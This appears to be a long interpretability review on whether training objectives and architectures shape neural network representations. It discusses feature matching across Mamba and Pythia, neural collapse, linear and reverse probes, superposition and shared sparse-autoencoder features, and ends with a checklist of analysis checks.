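It is easier to change the architecture while keeping the objective fixed. Mamba is a language model without attention layers. It compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size state, which it updates at each token. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a Mamba model with Pythia, a transformer of similar size. Both models learned next-token prediction on the same text and use the same tokenizer.

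Individual units in the two networks showed almost no correspondence. Wang and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders to extract 24,576 features from each layer. They recorded every feature's activity on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature i, they then found the best match among all of Mamba's features:

score(i) = max over j of r(pᵢ, mⱼ)

where pᵢ and mⱼ are the activities of the two features and r is their correlation. Two further comparisons provide a ceiling.

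| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba's features | 0.74 |
| Features of another Pythia model, trained with a new seed | 0.76 |
| Features from a second autoencoder on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Architecture accounts for little of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect score. Retraining only the autoencoder already lowers the average to 0.81, retraining Pythia lowers it to 0.76, and changing the architecture lowers it by only another 0.02. The comparison slightly favours Mamba because it has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, which gives twice as many candidates for the best match. Even so, this is the strongest evidence in language models that different architectures learn similar features from the same objective and data.

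The features also appeared in a similar order. For instance, the best match for a feature in Pythia's layer 4 was most likely to be around layer 8 in Mamba, at the same relative depth.

But many of the best matches are between simple features. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, and most pairs with correlations close to 1 respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or part of a word. Both networks receive these tokens as input, so we would expect both to represent them. Matches for more complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. These features also matched less well between two Pythia models, so the difference in architecture isn't the only reason for their lower correlations.

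Matching features also does not guarantee matching distances, because two networks can share every feature but weight them differently. If these two models gave identical probabilities, Roeder's theorem would apply to their last layers, but it would still allow them to weight features differently.

Nagaraj (2026) repeated the comparison in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, using a Mamba model of the same size, a smaller Pythia and 10 million tokens. Nagaraj measured the Jaccard similarity between features, which is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. Nagaraj reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features clustered towards the upper end of the scale and finds no sign of systematic divergence. Wang and colleagues found many imperfect matches even between two Pythia models, which is hard to reconcile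 with this result, so Nagaraj's method may be too lenient to detect differences.

### Do decoders resemble one another?

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared three decoders (Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral) with the encoder of FLAN-T5, using 24 pairs of related words or synonyms as inputs. The table gives the scores for the middle layers.

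| Comparison | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Two decoders | 0.16–0.42 | 0.19–0.43 |
| A decoder and FLAN-T5 | 0.01–0.11 | 0.10–0.40 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 only | 0.013–0.015 | 0.18–0.30 |
| The same two models, untrained | 0.81–0.82 | 0.05–0.06 |

Under CKA, the decoders are more similar to each other than to FLAN-T5. Neighbour overlap does not show this separation, because its scores for pairs of decoders largely fall in the same range as its scores for decoders paired with FLAN-T5. CKA similarity is also far higher among the untrained networks than among the trained ones, which is a reason to distrust CKA here.

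Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this reversal to a few very large activations in the trained models. If one unit in each network has far larger activations than all the others, linear CKA is approximately the squared correlation between those two units. A score of 0.013 would then mean the two units have a correlation of about 0.11, and would depend on almost nothing else in the representation. The small number of inputs may also partly explain the high score for untrained networks. For n = 48 inputs and layers of d = 768 independent Gaussian units, the chance level is approximately d/(n + d) = 0.94.

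Even a reliable separation between FLAN-T5 and the decoders would not identify the cause, because FLAN-T5 differs from them in its bidirectional attention, its pretraining objective and its data. The decoders could resemble one another because of causal attention, next-token prediction or both.

Very uneven representations also occur outside decoders. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reports that no layer of ELMo, BERT or GPT-2 had word representations spread evenly in all directions. These models include both recurrent and transformer layers, and both masked and next-token prediction, so this prominent property of the geometry does not depend on which of these architectures or objectives is used.

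### Predicting the architecture from the shape

If architecture affects the geometry, it should be possible to identify the architecture from the geometry alone. Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Topology to Retrieval* with 27 text-embedding models, which represent whole texts so that a search query lies close to relevant documents. They measured the dimension, density, clustering and evenness of each model's representations of 11 document collections, then used a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the model was an encoder or a decoder.

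Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two types, was 0.98, against a stated baseline of 0.72 for always guessing the commoner type. But a single measure, the effective rank, did equally well. It is defined as

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of the variance along direction k. The representation with equal weights for shape and colour has an effective rank of 2, while the one with weights 3 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.38. The value can't exceed the length of the representation. An embedding of 384 numbers can never have an effective rank of 500, but one of 4,096 numbers can.

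The decoders in this set usually have longer embeddings. All the models whose embeddings have 384 or 768 numbers are encoders, and all those with 4,096 are decoders, so the classifier could succeed by detecting length. Embedding length is part of the architecture, but engineers could choose a different length for either type.

Rottach and colleagues could compare encoders and decoders only at a length of 1,024, where balanced accuracy was 0.78 against a baseline of 0.80. The baseline seems to be an ordinary accuracy, since guessing one type every time would score 0.80 if four of the five models were of that type. The same guess always has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so 0.78 may be better than guessing. But with only one model of the other type, and a standard deviation of 0.26 across the tests, the result is too uncertain to show whether encoders and decoders have different shapes at equal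 length.

### Does next-token prediction lead to neural collapse?

Next-token prediction is a form of classification in which each possible token is a class. The theory of neural collapse might therefore seem to explain the geometry of language models as it does that of image classifiers. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, explain why its usual conditions fail:

- A simplex can have at most one more class than the representation has dimensions, but language models have tens of thousands of tokens and far fewer units in the last layer.
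- Some tokens are much more common than others.
- The same text can continue in different ways.
- Training usually stops after a few passes, long before the loss approaches zero.

The third problem is enough to rule out complete collapse. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, begin with "Once upon a time", but only about three quarters of those continue with a comma. The network gives this phrase a single representation, which can't equal the class means of both the comma and another token unless those means coincide.

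Wu and Papyan trained 230 transformers on these stories, with 1 to 12 layers and 64 to 1,024 units per layer, for up to ten passes over the data. The vocabulary had 29,233 tokens. They tested whether the properties of neural collapse became stronger with larger models and more training.

| Property | Did it become stronger? |
|---|---|
| Texts with the same next token cluster together | Yes, more with width than with depth |
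| All class means are equally far apart | Not consistently; the angles became more uneven in larger models |
| Class means spread out over a sphere | Yes |
| Each token's classifier weights line up with its class mean | No |
| The network picks the token with the nearest class mean | Yes, increasingly |

The models therefore moved towards a looser arrangement than a simplex, in which tokens spread out but some pairs remain closer than others. The evidence for tighter clusters has a weakness. For two tokens whose class means are a distance D apart, Wu and Papyan measure

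(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2D⁴)

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances within the two classes. Neural-collapse studies normally divide by D², which makes the measure independent of scale. With D⁴, doubling every activation cuts the value to a quarter without changing the shape at all. Wu and Papyan also found that the class means became longer with width and training, so part of the apparent tightening could be growth in overall scale.

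Súkeník and colleagues prove that deep transformers approach an unconstrained features model. Unlike their proof of collapse, this proof doesn't require each text to have only one possible next token, so the result still applies when collapse is impossible. In the version of the model for ambiguous text, identical texts share a representation, and the ideal geometry depends on the loss, the width of the last layer and which tokens follow each text. The theorem still has other restrictions, such as a single weight layer in each feed-forward part.

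### Fine-tuning a trained model

Fine-tuning can change the objective without changing the architecture. When Wu and colleagues compared language models before and after fine-tuning on other tasks, the higher layers had changed more than the lower ones. Freezing the bottom layers during fine-tuning left performance about the same. This resembles the results for image classifiers. The biomedical detour had its clearest effect in the low layers, but the two studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues measured the total change in each layer, whereas Touchent and de la Clergerie measured how much more each layer changed than it would have with a new random seed. The middle and deep layers of the biomedical encoders also changed heavily, but under either objective.

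Contrastive fine-tuning, which engineers often use to make text-embedding models, should increase the overall spread of the representations, because spreading texts out can greatly reduce the loss. Suppose a query has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the right document and 0.90 with a wrong one, as can happen when all texts point in roughly the same direction. At a temperature of 0.1, the contrastive loss is 0.47. Moving the wrong document to a similarity of 0 reduces the loss to less than 0.0001.

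Rottach and colleagues compared models that all represent texts for search. Representations were more similar in shape within a model family than across families, and CKA gave a similar pattern. This suggests that training models for the same purpose does not remove earlier differences between them. Families share training data and starting weights as well as architecture, so the cause is uncertain. The study also did not measure the models before fine-tuning, so its results do not show how far the new objective changed their representations.

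Reinforcement learning after pretraining could be a better-controlled test, because the architecture, attention pattern and starting weights can stay the same while the objective changes. None of these studies isolates reinforcement learning's effect on the geometry.

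## What can be read from a representation if the objective shaped it?

Researchers often treat a cluster or a direction in a network's representations as a sign of what the network has learned. For example, someone might find that the representations of circles form one tight cluster and those of squares form another, and conclude that the network has the concept of a circle. Here, a concept is a representation of a property that also works on inputs unlike the training examples. A network uses the concept if changing that representation changes the output.

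If the training objective shapes the geometry, the inference from cluster to concept is weaker than it looks:

1. The objective rewards a particular structure, such as one cluster for each label.
2. A network that does well on the objective will tend to have that structure, however it solves the task.
3. An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first.
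4. Finding the structure therefore shows that training worked, but it is weak evidence that the network has a concept or uses it.

The third premise is Bayes' rule:

odds of a concept afterwards = odds before × P(structure | concept) / P(structure | no concept)

Suppose 99% of networks that have a concept form tight clusters of training images, but so do 95% of networks that lack it. Seeing such clusters should then raise the probability that a network has the concept from 50% to only 51%. If the clusters are of new images, and form in 90% of networks with the concept and 10% of those without it, seeing them should raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

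The second premise depends on how close training gets to the optimum. Kornblith and colleagues' ImageNet networks ended training well short of it, so the loss doesn't guarantee tight clusters in practice.

The conclusion can also be taken too far. If a network correctly names new circles in any colour, size and lighting, something in it tracks circles, and it would be odd to deny that the network has the concept just because training rewarded it for naming them. But the evidence for the concept is the network's accuracy on new images, and the cluster adds little to that evidence.

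### Clusters, missing features and directions

Class clusters fit the argument best. Networks form tight clusters of training images even when the labels are random.

A missing feature is harder to interpret. When von Kügelgen and colleagues added colour distortion to large crops, background hue almost disappeared from the representation. This shows that the augmentation worked, but not that colour is irrelevant to the objects, because the researchers had already treated it as irrelevant by choosing that augmentation. The loss of object class under small crops was more informative, because it revealed a shortcut (matching background colours) that the researchers had not intended.

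A linear probe may also fail because the feature is encoded non-linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. But a flexible probe can learn the task by itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the representation.

A probe can find a concept direction that the network does not use. Suppose a network represents the four coloured shapes as (s, c), where s is the shape and c is the colour, and its output depends only on s. A linear probe can recover the colour perfectly, but changing c never changes the output. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about a feature on a scale that runs from its presence in the representation to an explanation of the network's computation.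 They place a successful probe near the bottom. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

### Structure that the loss did not ask for

One reply is that the argument applies only to structure the objective rewards. SimCLR is trained without class labels, yet its deeper layers group images by class. This grouping can't simply reproduce the training labels, so it should count as stronger evidence than the same grouping in a network trained on labels.

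This is a good reply, but it rules out only one alternative explanation. The structure could also come from the inputs or the architecture. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), for example, studies a network trained to generate promising molecules that chemists could make. Linear probes could read physical and chemical properties of 32,054 molecules from its representations, although these properties were not its training targets. The probes worked about equally well on an untrained copy. Training had changed the network, since only the trained version could generate good molecules, but the probes did not detect the change.

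Untrained copies are therefore a better baseline than random guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares a trained language model with 100 copies of it, each with new random weights. Because the architecture and inputs are the same, the comparison shows how much more probes can read from the model after training. For a representation of space, probes on the trained model's final layers clearly did better than this baseline.

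Evidence is also stronger when a feature recurs across objectives. If networks trained on labels, captions and pairs of views all share a feature, no single loss explains it. Mahner and colleagues found that widely shared dimensions are easier for people to interpret, which fits this view. But the networks may have been trained on the same photographs and share design choices, so their agreement doesn't settle where the feature came from.

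### Running the probe backwards

A linear probe can succeed on two different geometries. The property it recovers might account for most of the variation in the representation, or it might be one of many properties that a probe can extract from a mixture of features. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) prove in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that probe accuracy can't distinguish these cases when the network is wide enough. Given enough random features, a linear probe can recover almost any property that varies smoothly with the input.

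They therefore also run the probe backwards, predicting the representation f from the known factors z behind the image, such as an object's position:

reverse R² = 1 − average of ‖f − (Wz + μ)‖² / average of ‖f − mean of f‖²

Here W and μ are the best linear prediction. The score is the share of the representation's variance that the factors explain linearly.

In the lopsided representation (3s, c), a probe reads colour perfectly. But colour contributes 1 unit of variance out of 10, so its reverse R² is 0.1, compared with 0.9 for shape. A single factor could reach at most 0.9 here, because the strongest direction holds nine tenths of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues compute such a ceiling for every network:

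ceiling = variance along the r strongest directions / total variance

where r is the number of independent factors. Colour reaches 0.11 of its ceiling and shape reaches 1.

A simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues shows how training affects the reverse score. They passed two hidden factors through 256 random cosine functions and then through a network with 1,024 units per layer. A probe recovered the factors perfectly from both the trained and the random networks. The reverse R² was 0.99 after training with strong weight decay, 0.78 after training without it and about 0.2 for random weights. Weight decay penalises the large output weights needed to read a factor from a weak direction, so this part of the objective pushes the factors into the strong directions.

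They then tested six published vision transformers on cartoon scenes of four people and two animals. The factors were the 12 coordinates of these figures. For each model they made an untrained copy, whose scores are in brackets.

| Network | Training | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | Self-supervised | 0.86 (0.45) | 0.257 (0.023) | 0.38 (0.04) |
| DINOv3, base | Self-supervised | 0.91 (0.66) | 0.188 (0.023) | 0.31 (0.04) |
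| DINOv3, large | Self-supervised | 0.91 (0.74) | 0.169 (0.024) | 0.26 (0.05) |
| DINOv2, base | Self-supervised | 0.91 (0.58) | 0.224 (0.028) | 0.35 (0.05) |
| DeiT, base | Labels | 0.89 (0.55) | 0.186 (0.020) | 0.27 (0.04) |
| CLIP, base | Image-text | 0.87 (0.45) | 0.174 (0.020) | 0.27 (0.04) |

Training raised the reverse score far more than the probe score. But even in the trained networks, the positions explained only about a sixth to a quarter of the variance. The rest could be other properties of the scene or non-linear functions of the positions.

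From the small to the large DINOv3, the probe R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. A property can therefore be decoded more accurately without becoming more central to the geometry. This trend comes from only three models, and it doesn't imply that the larger ones are worse, because a general-purpose network should represent much more than the positions of six figures.

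An untrained network can lose information that was easy to read from the image, which weakens the comparison with untrained networks. On the raw pixels, reduced to a 32-by-32 grid, a linear probe recovered the positions with an R² of 0.995. The pixels also reached 0.42 of their ceiling, more than any network in the table. For these factors, neither score shows that a network has learned anything that wasn't already available in the input.

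High reverse scores can be misleading too. On dSprites, a set of images of simple white shapes on black, an untrained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 and the trained one only 0.09, although decoding worked better with the trained network. Position and size account for much of the variation in such simple images, so a network that barely transforms its input can score well. The way the researchers coded the factors as numbers also affected whether the trained or untrained version scored higher for two of the six pairs of network and benchmark.

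Changing the drawing style gave stronger evidence of learning. Kutluozen and colleagues fitted a probe to drawings in one style and tested it on drawings in another style with the same layout of figures. For the base DINOv3, the average correlation with the true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles, compared with 0.51 and 0.23 for its untrained copy. (These results average over patches, whereas the table uses the class token.) CLIP scored about the same across styles as its untrained copy, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.31.

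### Does a well-spread representation keep track of what is where?

Some objectives, such as LeJEPA's, reward the overall spread of the representation. In *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, Chung and Kim (2026) tested whether measures of spread predict binding, which here means the ability to represent which shape is in which position.

Each of the 500 trials begins with an image of two shapes side by side, such as a red circle on the left and a green square on the right. Four candidate images follow, all in other colours. One has a circle on the left and a square on the right, two have the shapes swapped, and one has a circle in both places. The network's choice is the candidate whose representation has the highest cosine similarity to that of the first image. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

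Chung and Kim compared the scores of 26 encoders with several measures of spread, including isotropy and effective dimension:

isotropy = 1 − λ₁ / Σλ

effective dimension = (Σλ)² / (D Σλ²)

where the λs are the variances along the representation's main directions, λ₁ is the largest and D is the number of units. Neither predicted binding (r = 0.11 and 0.10). The four coloured shapes suggest why. The shape-only and colour-only representations have identical variances, so both formulas give them the same score, although only one of them distinguishes circles from squares.

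Sensitivity to changes in the input was a better predictor. The Jacobian J is a table of how fast each output number changes as each pixel changes. Its singular values σ measure how strongly the network responds along independent directions of input change. Chung and Kim summarise how evenly these responses are spread:

Jacobian effective rank = (Σσ)² / Σσ²

Four equal values give a rank of 4, while values of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.6. The rank was estimated from 32 random directions at each of 100 photographs, so it could not exceed 32. Its correlation with binding was 0.69. Some results show that the two kinds of measure behave differently.

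| Encoder | Architecture | Isotropy | Jacobian effective rank | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | ResNet-50 | 0.91 | 28.8 | 44.6% |
| VICReg | ResNet-50 | 0.91 | 28.8 | 43.6% |
| SwAV | ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 29.9 | 34.0% |
| DINOv2, base | Transformer | 0.94 | 24.2 | 30.2% |
| MAE, base | Transformer | 0.33 | 27.9 | 18.2% |
| ConvNeXt, large | Convolutional | 0.89 | 14.1 | 16.0% |
| CLIP, base | Transformer | 0.91 | 20.8 | 13.8% |

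Chung and Kim attribute the pattern to the training objective. If an augmentation changes the input by a small amount δ, the output changes by about Jδ, where J is the network's Jacobian. The decorrelation penalties in Barlow Twins and VICReg act on the correlations among these output changes, which should keep the responses even.

These encoders can't establish this, because the three best at binding are also the only ResNet-50s. SwAV, which learns by assigning views to clusters and has no decorrelation penalty, has the highest Jacobian rank, which suggests that the architecture is at least partly responsible. Without the three ResNets, the correlation between Jacobian rank and binding in the published scores drops from 0.69 to about 0.46. Chung and Kim control for representation length and number of parameters, but not for the type of network. Untrained networks had similar ranks whatever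 their design, so any effect of architecture must arise during training.

The measure has more support in a narrower comparison of 13 versions of CLIP, all transformers trained with the same objective. Among these models, the Jacobian rank had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy at choosing the right caption for a photograph over a subtly altered one, though 13 is a small sample.

Only five of the 26 encoders scored above 25% on the binding task, and most of the image-text models scored about 13%, which is too low to be explained by guessing over 500 trials. Something must have made the wrong candidates systematically more similar. The task therefore tests whether binding dominates the distances between representations, and an encoder could fail it while still representing binding in directions that affect those distances less. Chung and Kim did not train probes to look for this information.

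More specific geometric measures can predict when a model will fail to combine concepts. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the angles between concepts' directions in language models. In a task with commands such as "jump twice", small models trained from scratch made more errors when these directions were close together. Angles also predicted errors in larger models when a question required two facts or asked for a fact in another language. The two studies are compatible because isotropy summarises the whole cloud, whereas these angles concern the concepts that the model has to combine.

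### More features than dimensions

Concept directions are also hard to interpret because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120° apart. When the first feature is 1 and the others are 0, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, leaving the correct values. If the first two features are both 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half their true value. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

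The same triangle is the ideal arrangement for a classifier with three labels, where it separates the classes and no features share dimensions to save space. So we can't tell from the shape alone which explanation applies.

Superposition can also make linear probes fail. Two features can share a single dimension if one pushes the activation up and the other pushes it down. Shi and colleagues show that as the features become rarer, a decoder with ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each.

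*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which introduced this account, found that small networks arranged their features in regular geometric figures, but cautioned that such neat structure was probably "at least partly idiosyncratic to the toy model". Later experiments support that caution, because the arrangement changes with the loss, the data and the network's width.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) changed only the loss used to train a network with 50 hidden units to apply ReLU to each of 100 input features. With squared error, the network learned half the features perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. It used five to seven units for each feature, and each unit contributed to ten to twelve features. Every other exponent above 2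 that they tried had the same effect.

The exponent applied to the error can change which solution has the lower loss. Suppose a network can either learn one feature perfectly and ignore another, with errors of 0 and 1, or share its units between them, with an error of 0.8 on each. The total squared error is 1 for the first solution and 1.28 for the second. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.82, so sharing has the lower loss. Someone looking for units with a single meaning would therefore reach opposite conclusions about two networks with the same architecture and data but different exponents.

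Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the data in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* by training networks to compress and reconstruct lists recording which of 10,000 common words appear in each passage of Wikipedia. The directions for the 12 months formed a circle, like those that other researchers had found in language models. The months formed the same circle in the raw word counts, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. The circle therefore does not show that the network had a concept of the calendar. The network had kept a pattern of co-occurrence that helps with reconstruction. For example, a passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, so overlap between their directions helps the network reconstruct the list.

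Such a pattern depends on the data, the architecture and the weight-decay penalty together. In a simpler experiment with 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, networks with fewer than six hidden units arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten units they placed features in opposite pairs, and with 12 they made all the feature directions perpendicular. In the word experiment, clusters of related words were clear with 200 hidden units and weaker with 800, but weight decay restored them.

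Correlations in the data can also lead separate training runs to similar geometries. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between 90 class directions in 30 dimensions across networks with different random starts. The correlation between two networks' angles was 0.17 when the input features were uncorrelated and 0.80 when they were all correlated with one another. A geometry that recurs across random starts may therefore come from the dataset.

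### The same output from different internals

Two networks can meet the same objective perfectly and still work differently inside, so the objective does not determine everything about a network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes an example. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture. The activations of any hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture, which lets people look at every unit.

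The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them. One series of choices led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then gave a network of the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

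In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features of the skull such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides do not become symmetric until the output layer. Changing one weight of the evolved network can widen the mouth or close one eye, while changing a weight of the trained network distorts the skull with no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled, because it represents one regularity in separate pieces that interfere with unrelated regularities.

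Kumar and colleagues looked at whether the trained network contains the same features in directions that don't line up with single units. They plotted the main directions of variation and moved the weights in random directions, and the disorder remained. These checks make a simple rotation unlikely, but they don't exclude every change of coordinates. Roeder's theorem doesn't apply here, because it covers only the last layer of networks that output probabilities.

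The example shows that a network can meet an objective without developing the structure a person would expect. It is much weaker evidence about large models, because Kumar and colleagues analyse three Picbreeder images in depth and extend the idea to language models mainly by analogy. The two networks also differ in more than their search method. Evolution built up the first network through a long series of simpler images, with people guiding each step, while the second learned a single image from scratch. Training on many related tasks might favour reusable parts more than training on one picture does.

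### One set of features for several models

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for features that recur across models. Researchers usually train one autoencoder per model and match the results afterwards. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead trained a single set of 6,144 features for three vision transformers with different objectives: DINOv2, SigLIP and a classifier trained on labels. Each model has its own encoder Eᵢ into the shared features and its own decoder Dⱼ out of them. At each step, they encode the activations Aᵢ of one model and try to reconstruct those of all three:

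loss = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − Dⱼ(Eᵢ(Aᵢ))‖

The shared features included colours, curves, dog faces and groups of animals. More than 1,000 of them were active about equally often in all three models. Other features were active mainly in one model. Several found only in DINOv2 related to perspective and depth, such as lines that converge towards a vanishing point. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that these features come from DINOv2's training on different views and hidden patches, which would make them an effect of the objective, but the three models also learned from different data.

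The autoencoder's own objective also shapes what it finds. Its loss rewards features that help to reconstruct all three models' activations, so finding shared features is partly a sign that training worked. As a partial check, Thasarathan and colleagues compared the shared features with those of autoencoders trained on each model separately. Between 23% and 38% of the shared features had a reasonably close match (a cosine similarity above 0.5), compared with none for random directions. The matched features are the better evidence, because the others might be real features that separate training misses or might be products of the joint training.

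The study also reports that the features most often active in all three models at once tend to be the most important for reconstruction (r = 0.63, or 0.89 among the most common features). Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. Features that are active more often have more chances to be active in all three models together, and they also tend to have a higher average activation, which the importance measure uses. Mahner and colleagues, who extracted dimensions from each model separately, found almost no such relationship.

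Good scores do not prove that an autoencoder's features belong to the model. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

### Checks to run

Several checks follow from these results for anyone who wants to interpret a cluster or a direction:

- Write down in advance what the labels, pairs, loss and penalties reward. A structure on that list is mainly evidence that training worked.
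- Repeat the analysis on untrained copies of the network, and tune the probe separately for each. With one fixed penalty, Kutluozen and colleagues' probe reached an R² of 0.33 on an untrained DINOv3. With a tuned penalty it reached 0.66, so the fixed penalty had exaggerated the effect of training.
- Run the same analysis on the raw inputs. This is how Prieto and colleagues traced the circle of months to the text.
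- Report how much of the variance a property accounts for as well as how accurately a probe reads it, since equally accurate probes can hide very different distances.
- Test the structure on inputs that differ from those used to find it, such as a new drawing style.
- If a linear probe finds nothing, try a limited non-linear one before concluding that the information is gone.
- Retrain with new random weights, then with a different architecture, and then with different labels or augmentations. New random weights are the weakest of these tests, because correlations in the data can make such runs agree.
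- To claim that the network uses a feature, change the feature and measure the output. Try this on unfamiliar inputs too. Kutluozen and colleagues expect edits along directions that fail their tests to work less well there, but they have not yet tested this prediction.
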